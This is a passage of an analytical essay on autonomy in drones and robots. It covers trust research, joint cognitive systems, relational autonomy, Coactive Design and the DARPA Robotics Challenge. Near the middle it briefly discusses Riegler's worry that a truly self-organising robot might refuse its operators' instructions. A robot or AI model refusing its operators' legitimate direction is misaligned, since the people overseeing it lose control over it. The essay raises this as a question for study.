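One limitation is that the questions about harm concerned AI in general. A commander deciding whether to switch on a particular function in a particular drone might react more strongly. The machine's conduct would probably matter too. In *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues had people play a game with four robot partners, ranging from one that always did what the player wanted to one that acted entirely on its own. The more independent the robot was, the less in control the players felt, but their trust depended on whether the robot used its independence to help or to act unpredictably. If commanders are similar, a few months with a reliable drone should increase their confidence more than a better definition would.

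### Too much trust

A word that makes a machine sound capable can also make people careless with it. Tesla's "Autopilot" feature steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. A driver who takes the name literally might stop watching. This is over-trust in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, and it comes from the belief that the machine can manage without people, which may appeal to a tired driver but alarm a pedestrian.

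Experiments give this worry some support. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. It also cites a study in which Natarajan and Gombolay found that a robot's human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted it and complied with it. Greater trust can be reasonable, but it is excessive when the car still needs its driver.

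However, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites earlier work in which a highly human-like design made people perceive more risk, depending on how the AI's makers had designed it. The same features might therefore make a machine seem both more capable and more dangerous.

These experiments mostly changed a machine's design, and a label alone may have less effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that two recent studies of wording found no overall effect on how people judged AI products. In one of them, Dorsch and Deroy described the AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable". Neither study ruled out effects that depend on the technology and the exact words. "Autopilot" could have such an effect because, unlike "reliable", it suggests that the car drives itself.

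If the component view mainly makes people overestimate what the machine can do alone, inattention among crews is a more likely harm than the fear that the board regarded as the obstacle. Endsley's conundrum, in which people watch a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, would then be the more pressing problem. Telling commanders that autonomy depends on their own people would still be good advice, but its purpose would be to keep them alert rather than to reduce their fear.

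### Agent or tool

The main experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closest to testing component wording. It had 815 participants, all in the United States and without a background in computer science. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages on the subject, then answered more questions. For 718 participants, the pages came from real articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products.

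Hou and colleagues edited each set of articles into two versions. One presents the AI as an agent, describing recommender systems as "smart engines" that make predictions and influence what you buy. The other presents the AI as something people use, describing how companies use the systems to do both. This second version includes the people whom sociotechnical blindness leaves out, so if the board and Johnson and Verdicchio are right, its readers should worry less about losing control.

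Readers of the agent version did not fear the machines more, or not by enough to notice. Hou and colleagues compared how well their data fitted two hypotheses, that wording matters and that it doesn't. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Readers of the agent version were about a tenth of a point more worried on a five-point scale, in the direction the board would predict. For recommendation systems, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

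The topic of the articles mattered more. Agreement with the statements about losing control fell in every group, probably because the second set of statements was more extreme ("humans may no longer be able to turn them off"). It fell about 0.4 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. The other 97 participants read about catastrophic risks from AI, and their agreement fell least. They also ended with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. So a single reading session can change people's minds, but it seems to do so through what the text reports.

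Hou and colleagues caution that their participants read for less than an hour, and that hearing the same language for years could have a larger effect. This reservation is serious because the officers the board had in mind spent much of their careers working with roadmaps and levels.

Wording does affect some other judgements. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), people read about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice, and they assigned responsibility differently depending on whether the text described it as an agent or an instrument. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a similar pattern for a program that makes pictures, in which readers held the AI more responsible when the text described it as an artist than as an artist's tool. But neither experiment is about fear, and people can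 hold a machine responsible without being afraid of it.

None of these studies separates the effect of defining autonomy as a component from the effect of perceiving autonomy at all. Złotowski and colleagues compared robots that had autonomy with robots that lacked it, and Pauketat and colleagues did the same with Corion. Both groups in each experiment therefore learned to think of autonomy as something a machine has or doesn't have, which is the component view. Hou and colleagues varied whether people appeared in the story, but they also changed the verbs, so a model that "thinks" in one version has "mechanisms" in the other. Even their less human-like version is compatible with the component view, because a tool can contain autonomy as easily as an agent can.

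A direct test would keep the machine the same and change only the description of where its autonomy lies. One group of officers could read that a drone contains an autonomy package that brings it home if the radio fails. Another could read that the crew and the drone can together bring the aircraft home, by a rule the crew sets before take-off. Both groups would then say how likely the drone is to exceed its limits and how closely they would watch it, so their answers would reveal complacency as well as fear. The groups would most likely differ little or not at all. When Corion's perceived autonomy rose by 63 points out of 100, people's sense of harm barely moved, and a new definition would presumably affect how they see the machine much less than that.

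## What would it mean for autonomy to belong to people and machines together?

The joint view, now applied to drones, goes back at least to the early 1980s, when Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who later sat on the Defense Science Board's task force, developed an approach called cognitive systems engineering. The approach was partly a response to accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Baxter writes in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that organisations were introducing computers badly into complicated workplaces, while the usual models treated people as fairly simple processors of information. Woods observed in *Cognitive Technologies* that automation had also changed the operator's job, which now required less manual skill and more monitoring, planning and handling of faults.

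### Joint cognitive systems

Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to hold off disorder. More simply, it can control what it does. A person is a cognitive system, and so are some machines and organisations. A joint cognitive system is either a person using an artefact or two or more people together. It is the basic unit that cognitive systems engineers study.

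They prefer "co-agency" to "interaction" as the word for what the members do. A designer who sees a pilot and an autopilot as interacting treats them as two separate things exchanging signals, and tries to improve the exchange. If the designer sees them as co-agents instead, the question is how well they do one job together, flying the aircraft.

Hollnagel applied this to cars in 2006. He argued that designing around the human is as inadequate as designing around the machine, because both approaches set one part of the system against the other. The purpose of the driver and car together is to get through traffic safely, and the designer should help the pair stay in control. A lane warning and a collision warning might each work perfectly but still make the pair worse at driving if both sound at once and the driver attends to neither.

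Staying in control of what one does is close to the ordinary meaning of self-government, so this theory could easily be extended to say that the driver and car are autonomous together. But the theory is mainly about control. It also gives the analyst some choice over where to draw the boundary of a joint cognitive system, since Baxter says the boundary depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis.

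The idea is still in use. The *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes draft guidance for members whose work is likely to change because of machine learning.

### How a cockpit remembers

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, by Hutchins, provides the best-known evidence that a whole system can have mental abilities of its own. As an airliner slows to land, its crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing so that it can still hold the aircraft up. Each wing shape has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew therefore needs a new set of speeds for each landing, and needs them during some of the busiest minutes of the flight.

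On the MD-80, the jet Hutchins describes, the crew prepares these numbers 25 to 30 minutes before landing. The pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument, finds the card for that weight in a booklet, puts it where both pilots can see it, and reads the speeds aloud. The card for 122,000 pounds, for example, gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully out. Both pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the speeds on the card along the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, as the needle falls towards a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next flap setting and the other moves the lever.

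Hutchins argues that speed bugs, the markers on the airspeed dials, leave pilots' memories unchanged, so he disagrees with the usual description of them as memory aids. A pilot looks to see whether the needle is near a marker instead of recalling a number and comparing it with the dial. The speeds are stored in the booklet, on the card, on two dials and perhaps in two pilots' memories, and the crew checks these against one another several times. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit remembers the speeds, and that a complete theory of human memory wouldn't explain how it does so.

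The cockpit has some abilities that nobody designed. An orange marker on the airspeed dial shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide on the part of the scale that matters for landing. Pilots can therefore tell whether they are within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at any part of the base. An engineer who wrote the specification for a Boeing airspeed dial told Hutchins that the specification didn't give the width of the base.

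Hutchins had watched crews on more than 100 flights, and the procedure comes from an airline's manual, so there is little reason to doubt the facts. His interpretation is easier to dispute, because someone who thinks that only people remember can say that the two pilots did the remembering with the help of very good notes. Hutchins offers no experiment to decide between the two descriptions.

The claim that a calculation can be spread over several people and their tools is different from the claim that a person's thinking can extend into a tool. It is a much bigger step to say that the people and tools together form an agent. Blomberg argues in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that the extension of thinking into tools doesn't establish that such an agent exists. Critics such as the philosopher Robert Rupert reject even the extension, and say that thinking depends heavily on things outside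 the person but doesn't include them.

Their dispute also covers Hutchins's study of a navigation team on a navy ship. Two sailors measured the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone, another wrote them down, and a plotter drew lines on a chart to find the ship's position. The philosopher Ronald Giere called the team and its instruments a cognitive system because together they produced the answer. But he thought that only the plotter, and perhaps one or two others, knew where the ship was.

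One proposed way to decide where a system ends is to look at how much information its parts exchange. Parts that exchange a lot of information in many directions form one system, while a narrow, well-defined link marks a boundary. Blomberg points out that the ship's team does poorly on this test because its members were connected by telephone. A drone and its pilot, linked only by radio, would probably do no better, and a Mars rover that waits for the day's commands would do worse.

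Blomberg doesn't rule out agents made of people and tools. There might be a case for such an agent if the system works with information in a form that no member has in mind. Blomberg also sees no problem in studying people and tools as a unit when the aim is only to understand a workplace and improve its equipment. So an engineer can treat them as a joint cognitive system without taking a position on whether that system has a mind.

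### Safety as a property of the whole

Safety is a clearer example of a property that belongs to a whole, and it doesn't require believing in group minds. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact and that no part has alone. Testing a valve on a bench can show whether it is reliable, but not whether the chemical plant that uses it is safe.

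In Leveson's account, safety depends on a control structure in which regulators set limits for a company, managers for operators, and operators and software for the physical process. Reports travel back up so that each level can see whether the one below is keeping to its limits. Accidents happen when a limit is missing, wrong, or not enforced, which can occur without anything breaking.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is one of Leveson's examples. Most likely, sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had known that unfolding the legs could produce such a signal. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified.

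If autonomy resembles safety, unbounded autonomy would be a failure of the control structure. A machine would act without effective limits because people had set none or couldn't enforce those they had set. The remedy might be either a better report to the operator or a change to the machine. This is an attractive way to think about the danger, but it doesn't show that autonomy is itself an emergent property, which would require a definition of autonomy.

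### Autonomous from whom, and for what?

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study artificial agents and social behaviour, treat autonomy as a relation. Their idea fits into a simple schema:

**x is autonomous from y, for task z, in conditions C.**

*Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) explains that a system can be autonomous from one party but not another, for one goal but not another, and in one context but not another. A drone that flies home when its radio link fails is autonomous from its pilot for the task of returning, as long as it can still work out its position. It may not be autonomous from the satellites it uses to find that position, and it isn't autonomous from its commander for the task of deciding what to film.

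The schema also explains the two everyday meanings of autonomy that Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish. Self-sufficiency is autonomy from anyone whose help the machine would otherwise need, and self-directedness is autonomy from anyone whose orders it would otherwise have to follow. A student driver with a silent instructor in the next seat has a good deal of self-directedness but perhaps not enough self-sufficiency.

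In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) treat autonomy as the opposite of dependence on another agent or on the surroundings for something needed to reach a goal. They add that joining a group can reduce or increase an agent's autonomy. A soldier in a unit has to obey orders, but the unit also provides a radio, a map and a medic, which allow the soldier to go much further from base. IAS-Research's *Outonomy project description* (2020) asks how new levels of autonomy emerge when autonomous systems interact, and how these then limit or expand the autonomy of their members.

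Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, which is freedom in how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. The drone has at most executive autonomy.

The schema doesn't restrict x, which could be a drone, a pilot, the two together or a whole air force. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) calls autonomy a relational concept and then analyses which features of an agent's own architecture determine it. One can therefore hold that autonomy is relational and still look for its source inside the machine.

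### Sugar and traffic jams

The case for the joint view often runs together three claims:

- Autonomy is relative to a task and its surroundings.
- Autonomy comes about through interaction.
- Autonomy belongs to the whole system.

Bradshaw and colleagues clearly accept that autonomy is relative and that it comes about through interaction. It is less clear whether they think it belongs to people and machines as a whole. They quote the Defense Science Board's joint definition, apparently with approval, but they themselves say that autonomy "isn't a discrete property of a work system". The board therefore defends the claim about the whole more clearly, even though its definitions vary.

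A property can depend on circumstances and still belong to one part rather than to the whole. Sugar dissolves easily in water and hardly at all in cooking oil, and more of it dissolves in hot water than in cold. People who call sugar "soluble" leave the liquid and the temperature unstated, much as people leave out the task when they call a drone "autonomous". Solubility is still a property of the sugar, because sand doesn't dissolve in the same glass of water, and the water can't explain that difference.

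The fact that people and machines interact also leaves open whether autonomy belongs to them together, because an event can need two participants while the ability behind it belongs to one. Sugar needs water to dissolve, but a lump of sugar in a dry jar is already soluble. Wheeler gives the example of a footballer who allows for the wind, or even uses it, to score from a free kick. The player can't control the wind, and the shot would have gone elsewhere without it, but the player still controls the shot.

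Sugar's ability to dissolve in water is separate from water's ability to dissolve sugar, so each substance has its own ability rather than a share in a joint one. Castelfranchi notes that every action relies on some process or agent outside the one who acts. If such reliance were enough to make an ability joint, every ability would be joint, and we would learn nothing specific about machines by calling their autonomy joint.

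Permission is a harder case, because people can give or withdraw it without touching the machine. A key can also lose its power to open a door without changing, when somebody changes the lock. We still say that the key used to open the door and now doesn't. A rover's freedom to choose its own path could belong to the rover in the same way.

A traffic jam, by contrast, isn't a property of any single car. The jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and it can last long after the cars that started it have left. Dissolving and jamming both depend on interaction, so interaction alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ because sugar itself dissolves once it has the surroundings it needs, whereas a car in heavy traffic gets stuck but doesn't become a jam.

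This suggests testing for autonomy by giving the machine the surroundings it needs and seeing whether it does the task itself or only contributes to it. When the radio fails and the drone flies home, the drone does the task, so this autonomy belongs to the drone as solubility belongs to sugar. But in the earlier supply truck example, the commander, the software and the sensor operator each did part of the search, and none of them could have found the trucks alone. If headquarters lets them search without intervening, the crew and the drone together are autonomous from headquarters for that task, and it is hard to name a smaller unit that is.

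Unlike its weight, a team's autonomy isn't just the sum of its members', because each member can gain autonomy while the team loses it. Parts that each work properly can fail together, as with the Polar Lander. Similarly, freedom to leave gives each of the two drones at the bridge more autonomy, but both may chase the same truck, which makes the pair less able to watch the bridge without someone stepping in.

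So the joint view is right about some tasks and wrong about others. Deciding whether it is right about a particular task requires an argument about that task, not just the observation that machines depend on people.

### Moving the boundary

A bomb-disposal robot that an operator drives with a joystick acts only on the operator's commands. When we treat the robot and the operator as one system, those commands become internal regulation, like signals from a person's brain to a hand. If headquarters has told the team to clear a building and expects to hear nothing until the job is done, the team is highly autonomous, although the robot has almost no autonomy.

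The reverse is also possible. A more advanced robot might find its own way through the building while its team has to call headquarters before entering each room.

| x | From y | For task z | In conditions C | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick robot | Its operator | Moving through the building | The radio link works | No |
| Joystick robot and operator | Headquarters | Clearing the building | One general order, then no contact | Yes |
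| Path-finding robot | Its operator | Moving through the building | Rooms like those in its tests | Yes |
| Path-finding robot and operator | Headquarters | Clearing the building | Permission needed for every room | No |

All four answers can be true, because they are about different things. A buyer who is told that a "system" is highly autonomous should therefore ask what the seller counts as part of the system. An army that wants teams to work without constant instructions might gain more from changing its rules about calling headquarters than from buying the better robot.

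*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) recounts a similar example from the philosophy of biology. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde described a cat that pulls her newborn kitten close to keep it warm. They said the kitten isn't an agent here, because its movement comes from its mother. Fred Cummins answered that if one treats the family as a single system, the movement comes from inside that system, which could then count as an agent.

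If autonomy can belong to people and machines together, nearly any object can be part of an autonomous system. A puppet is not autonomous by itself, but it forms an autonomous system with its puppeteer, as a toaster does with its owner. If we can always draw a wide enough boundary, the autonomy of the whole is too easy to establish to be interesting.

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, would draw the system's boundary by how its elements work together, regardless of where they are. The system would then include a drone's distant pilot but not a passer-by standing under the drone. This is a sensible rule for engineers, and getting the boundary right can have practical consequences. Under *free flight*, for example, pilots choose more of their own route and controllers choose less. *Flight decks and free flight* argues that this would not only add to the pilots'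 work but also change the boundaries of the joint cognitive systems in the air and on the ground. Researchers who looked only at pilots' performance would miss the changes in the rest of those systems.

Even if the analyst's purpose determines the boundary, the autonomy of the whole is more than a way of looking at things. The analyst chooses which system to ask about, but doesn't choose the answer. Whether the team needs permission to enter the next room is a fact, and so is whether the robot needs someone to steer it. Someone who draws the boundary around the machine can make the same argument. Moving the boundary shows that autonomy can exist at both levels, but gives no reason to think that only the larger system's autonomy is real.

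### Systems that make themselves

Biology offers a way to avoid this choice, because a living thing seems to set its own boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms as autopoietic, or self-producing. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane that holds them together. The network of processes keeps producing its own parts, and in doing so it separates itself from its surroundings.

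Varela later generalised this into a definition of autonomy that can also apply to non-living things. A system is autonomous if it has organisational closure, which means that its own organisation determines how it behaves. Outside events can disturb the system and trigger changes, but they don't determine what those changes are.

A drone and its crew don't produce themselves. A factory makes the aircraft, and a training school supplies the pilots. John Mingers raised the same objection to treating human groups as self-producing. A group doesn't make its members, who can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. A whole air force comes somewhat closer to producing itself, since it trains its own crews, repairs its own aircraft and decides who may join. It depends on money and parts from outside, but a cell also depends on food from outside. Unlike a cell, though, an air force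 was created by a government, which could also abolish it.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to make the idea work for groups by saying that they consist of communications rather than people, and that these communications lead to more communications. Mingers thought this failed to explain how the messages arise from the people who send them. Luhmann's theory would also be an odd basis for the joint view, because in it, physical things can affect a group only when its members communicate about them. The drone would then be something the crew talks about rather than part of the system.

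Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions for agency. An agent has to be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. The last condition excludes the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which start within the patient but serve none of the patient's purposes. They don't list being alive as a condition, and Tomczyk argues that a person closely coupled to a device can meet all three, as can some groups, though neither the coupled system nor the group is alive as a whole.

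The argument about devices is not convincing. Tomczyk accepts that the human being is the part that meets the conditions, but then treats the person and the device together as the agent. A coat may keep someone alive in winter, but that doesn't make the person and the coat together a living thing. If the operator already has a boundary, initiative and goals before switching on the robot, the robot extends the reach of an existing agent rather than helping to make one.

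Groups are a better example. Tomczyk cites Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, which can get a newcomer to go to the back though no one person in it can. This power comes from people standing there and following a norm together, so it resembles the traffic jam more than the sugar. A drone crew with firm rules about when an aircraft may leave its post has a little of this power over its own members. Software can encode some of those rules, and then the machine helps maintain the group.

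In a 2007 review of what "autonomy" means in artificial life, Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo distinguished two easily confused ideas: constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system makes and maintains itself, and behavioural autonomy, which concerns how it acts and which robots can have in varying degrees. Aguilera (2016), in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, also studies the autonomy of an agent's behaviour separately from the self-production of its body. The crew members are constitutively autonomous because they are alive, but neither the drone nor the drone and crew as a whole is. The biological standard therefore doesn't support either side in an argument about how drones behave.

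It may also be unwise for anyone buying a robot to want it to meet this standard. In *The paradox of autonomy*, Riegler (2008) starts from the view that household robots need more autonomy to cope with unpredictable people. Riegler argues that a robot which truly organised itself would have goals completely independent of ours, and that people could no longer instruct it. People who made a robot autonomous so that they could live with it might then be unable to deal with it at all.

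That seems too pessimistic, since people organise themselves and still take instructions every day. Castelfranchi explains that an agent that runs itself can adopt somebody else's goal out of kindness, for payment or because both want the same result. A self-organising robot could be a good colleague if it had a reason like these to adopt its operator's goals, but it could also refuse. The joystick robot can't refuse, which makes it easy to work with, and it adds to its team's autonomy without having any goals of its own.

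## How are machines designed for joint work, and does it improve results?

To make good use of a robot in another building, an operator must see what it is doing, have some idea what it will do next, and be able to change what it does. Matthew Johnson, who helped write the seven myths, built a design method around these needs at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complain that most advice about teamwork is too abstract for engineers to build from. Their method is meant to turn that advice into requirements that programmers can implement.

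### The Coactive Design procedure

The method starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other while they work. Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies from soft ones. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependency when the load weighs 60, because it can't do the job without help. A robot that recognises a coffee mug most of the time has a soft dependency, because it can usually fetch the mug alone but is more reliable when a person glances at the camera picture.

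Help also tends to create new needs. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around safely, and the dog relies on the person to control where they go. A designer who adds one kind of help therefore has to look for the further dependencies it creates.

The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Break the task into steps, and list the knowledge, skills and equipment that each step requires.
2. For each step, list the possible arrangements, such as the robot performing while the person supports, or the reverse.
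3. Rate how well each party could perform the step, and how much each could help the other.
4. Look for places where help is necessary or useful, and choose which of these to support.
5. For each one, work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build the features, then check whether they have upset any other step.

The ratings use four colours. A performer is green if it can do the step alone, yellow if it sometimes fails, orange if it can contribute but needs help, and red if it can't do the step. A supporter is green if its help would save time, yellow if its help would make the step more reliable, orange if its help is essential, and red if it can't help.

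Johnson and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a robot from T. W. Fong's doctoral work in 2001. The robot could steer round obstacles, but it couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. For a person to make that judgement, they have to see the obstacle, their answer has to change what the robot does, and they have to be able to rely on the robot to ask before it goes on. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

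That last detail matters for where autonomy lies, because whether the robot or the pair made the decision could depend on whether the operator happened to be looking at the screen.

### A robot at a door

Engineers at the same institute later applied the method to Nadia, a humanoid robot. Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, describe how an operator teaches it to open a door with a lever handle. The operator sets up each movement in a 3D picture of the scene, tries it on the real robot and adjusts it until it works. A simplified version of their analysis looks like this:

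| Step | Who performs | Who supports | What the operator must observe or predict | What the operator must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to stand | Operator, with some errors | Robot, by sending its position and a 3D scan | Whether the robot will hit anything there, and whether it can reach the handle | The spot, by dragging a marker |
| Walk to the spot | Robot | Operator, by checking where it stops | Where the robot has ended up | The start of the walk, and any second try |
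| Bring the hand to the handle | Robot | Operator, by setting the hand's position | Exactly where the handle is, and how the arm will reach it | The position and angle of the hand |
| Release the latch and push | Robot, with some failures | Operator, by correcting the movement | Whether the movement will release the latch | The path of the hand |
| Judge the result | Operator | Robot, by sending pictures | Whether the door has opened | Another attempt, if it hasn't |

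The robot needs information too, because it has to locate the door handle before it can reach for it. In 2023, it did this using a printed marker attached to the door.

The analysis was most useful for finding weak points. The 3D scan was too noisy to judge distances well, and the software had no preview of the whole robot standing at its destination. The engineers had trouble measuring the handle's position relative to the printed marker, and the flat camera picture didn't make up for that, so the operator had to go and look at the door. The operator also couldn't know beforehand whether a movement would release the latch. After a failure, the operator could walk up to the robot and press on its hand and the lever to feel how much force was needed.

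Teaching the robot to push the door open and walk through took 33 minutes. It could then repeat the sequence in 35 seconds, with no operator input after the first command.

The engineers later removed some of the weak points. In *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024), the robot, Nadia, found handles, knobs and push bars with its own cameras and got through most doors in 20 to 30 seconds. But it still relied heavily on human ingenuity. Nadia's shoulders were 85 per cent as wide as the door frame, and because the robot swayed as it walked, it hit the frame and fell. The engineers solved this by placing narrower footsteps by hand on either side of the threshold.

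By 2026 the institute had a newer robot, Alex, which does all its sensing and decision-making on board. Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, still apply Coactive Design to the software people use to teach and supervise the robot. Starting from scratch, an expert needs under two hours of active work before the robot first gets through a new kind of door unaided. If the operator's screen crashes halfway through, the robot can carry on or stop in a controlled way.

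A person and a robot develop the skill together, and the robot then uses it alone. By the test used to distinguish sugar from traffic jams, opening the door is the robot's own achievement once it has the surroundings it needs. So engineers who think of people and machines as a team can still build a machine that fits the component view quite well. This is consistent with Coactive Design, in which the operator's help is a means of getting the task done, and a designer can remove it when the robot no longer needs it.

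### The robotics contest

The method's best-known trial was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Department's research agency held between 2012 and 2015 to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. The first round, in 2013, took place entirely in simulation. Johnson and colleagues were part of the Florida team, one of 26 teams from eight countries that qualified. Each team remotely controlled a simulated humanoid called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap and turn a valve. Each task had five versions, with 30 minutes for each, and every signal took at least half a second to arrive.

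DARPA also limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage autonomous solutions. The Florida team decided to accept the penalty for using more data and focus on helping the operator and the robot work together.

The hose task shows how the analysis guided the team's decisions. Because a person can spot a hose at once, the team had the operator locate it rather than writing software to recognise it. The operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one in the picture, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to work out where to stand and reach. Over five runs, the operator had to correct that position 34 times as the robot's estimate of its own location drifted.

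The analysis led to the opposite decision about balance. With a delay of half a second, an operator can do almost nothing to stop a robot from falling, so the robot had to be able to balance alone, and the team put a lot of work into its walking software. Coactive Design is therefore compatible with the idea that some abilities belong to the machine, and it gives designers a way to find out which ones have to.

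For the arms, the team displayed a virtual arm that turned green if the real one could reach a position and red if it couldn't. The operator used it for 99 per cent of arm commands and controlled the joints one at a time for the other 1 per cent. Without joint-by-joint control, the team would have failed three of its five hose runs. A designer who looked only at how often people used each feature would probably have removed that control.

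The team also tried leaving the operator out. It recorded a successful grasp of the hose as a script, a fixed sequence of movements, and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose, an ability it hadn't needed while the operator did the grasping.

The team had believed one of the seven myths, the substitution myth, which holds that machines simply replace human effort. The operator had been both grasping and checking, but the script replaced only the grasping. Christoffersen and Woods discussed this myth in 2002, and it is the reason for the last step of the procedure.

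The team's first fix was to play the script one step at a time, with a preview of each movement, so that the operator could check the grasp. A bad grasp still meant starting again, so the final version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the contest the team used about ten scripts per hose run, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

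The Florida team won the round with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up had 39. The Florida robot fell 12 times, the same number as the runner-up's. Among the nine teams in the published results, the Florida team ranked third for speed and fourth for low data use, so the data limit hurt it less than one might expect.

The later rounds used real robots. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) reports that IHMC placed second in both the trials and the 2015 finals. In the finals, its robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and the team won a million dollars. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA challenge lessons feed new projects*, only three of the 23 teams in the finals finished every task within the hour, and several finished none.

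### What the placings can't show

Team IHMC placed first or second in all three rounds of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reviews that record, and the institute's later papers cite the article for how the method led to the team's success. But we can't tell from a contest how much of the success was due to the method.

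The teams differed in too many other ways for the competition to be a good comparison of methods. According to Boston Engineering (2022), some used an Atlas from DARPA and others brought their own robots, and every team had to build its own controls, displays and autonomous functions. The Florida team had very good walking software, which would have helped under any design philosophy. According to *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*, its software was so robust that DARPA asked after the second round that other teams be allowed to use it. If any of them did, the finals were an even poorer comparison.

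Other teams also believed in close cooperation between operator and robot. Carnegie Mellon University's team, whose approach The Robot Report describes as similar to the Florida team's, came third in the finals. TRACLabs, a company that kept its operator involved as much as possible, came fourth in the virtual round and sixth in the trials. Keeping a person involved wasn't enough to win, though these teams may have done it less systematically than the Florida team.

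Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. They make the modest, believable claim that others can repeat the method and use it to judge a design.

A proper test would give several groups of engineers the same robot and deadline, and teach the method to half the groups, chosen at random. That would be expensive, which may be why people rely on contests. The story of the scripts is better evidence than the medals in one respect, because the robot, team and task stayed the same while the operator's role changed. But the people telling it invented the method, and they don't give a failure rate for the early scripts to compare with the eight in 50.

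### High control and high automation

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaces the single scale from human control to computer control with two scales, one for how much control people have and one for how much the machine does. A design can then be high on both.

Shneiderman wants designers of most complex systems to aim for high automation and high human control together. One of his examples is the surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. Airbags and pacemakers, by contrast, have high automation and low human control because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano involves little automation and a lot of human control, which most pianists prefer. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both.

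A design can have too much automation or too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software. Shneiderman classes this as excessive automation. His example of excessive human control is a train whose driver can take a bend too fast, and he approves of systems that prevent this.

The trade-off between human control and automation that Shneiderman objects to often holds for a single decision. If an airbag inflates automatically, the driver doesn't decide when. But a task can involve several decisions, and giving some of them to a machine can increase a person's control over the result. With the surgical robot, the surgeon decides where to cut and the machine steadies the cut. Dividing control this way brings Shneiderman's scheme fairly close to Endsley's, which gives each function its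 own level.

Combining capable software with close human control is not always a good design. The early Mars rovers did this, and Bradshaw and colleagues called it under-reliance.

Shneiderman rejects the language of Coactive Design. He writes that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and names Johnson and colleagues as suggesting otherwise. He thinks designers who stop treating computers as teammates will make better use of what computers do well and be clearer about who is responsible. Yet the virtual arm that turned red when a position was out of reach is the sort of tool he recommends, because it left the operator in charge of a highly automated machine.

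The two approaches differ more over whether people and machines should influence each other. In Coactive Design, either party may warn, guide or ask something of the other, while Shneiderman wants people to operate devices. But his speed limits for trains let a machine overrule a person, so the approaches seem to differ less in practice than in wording.

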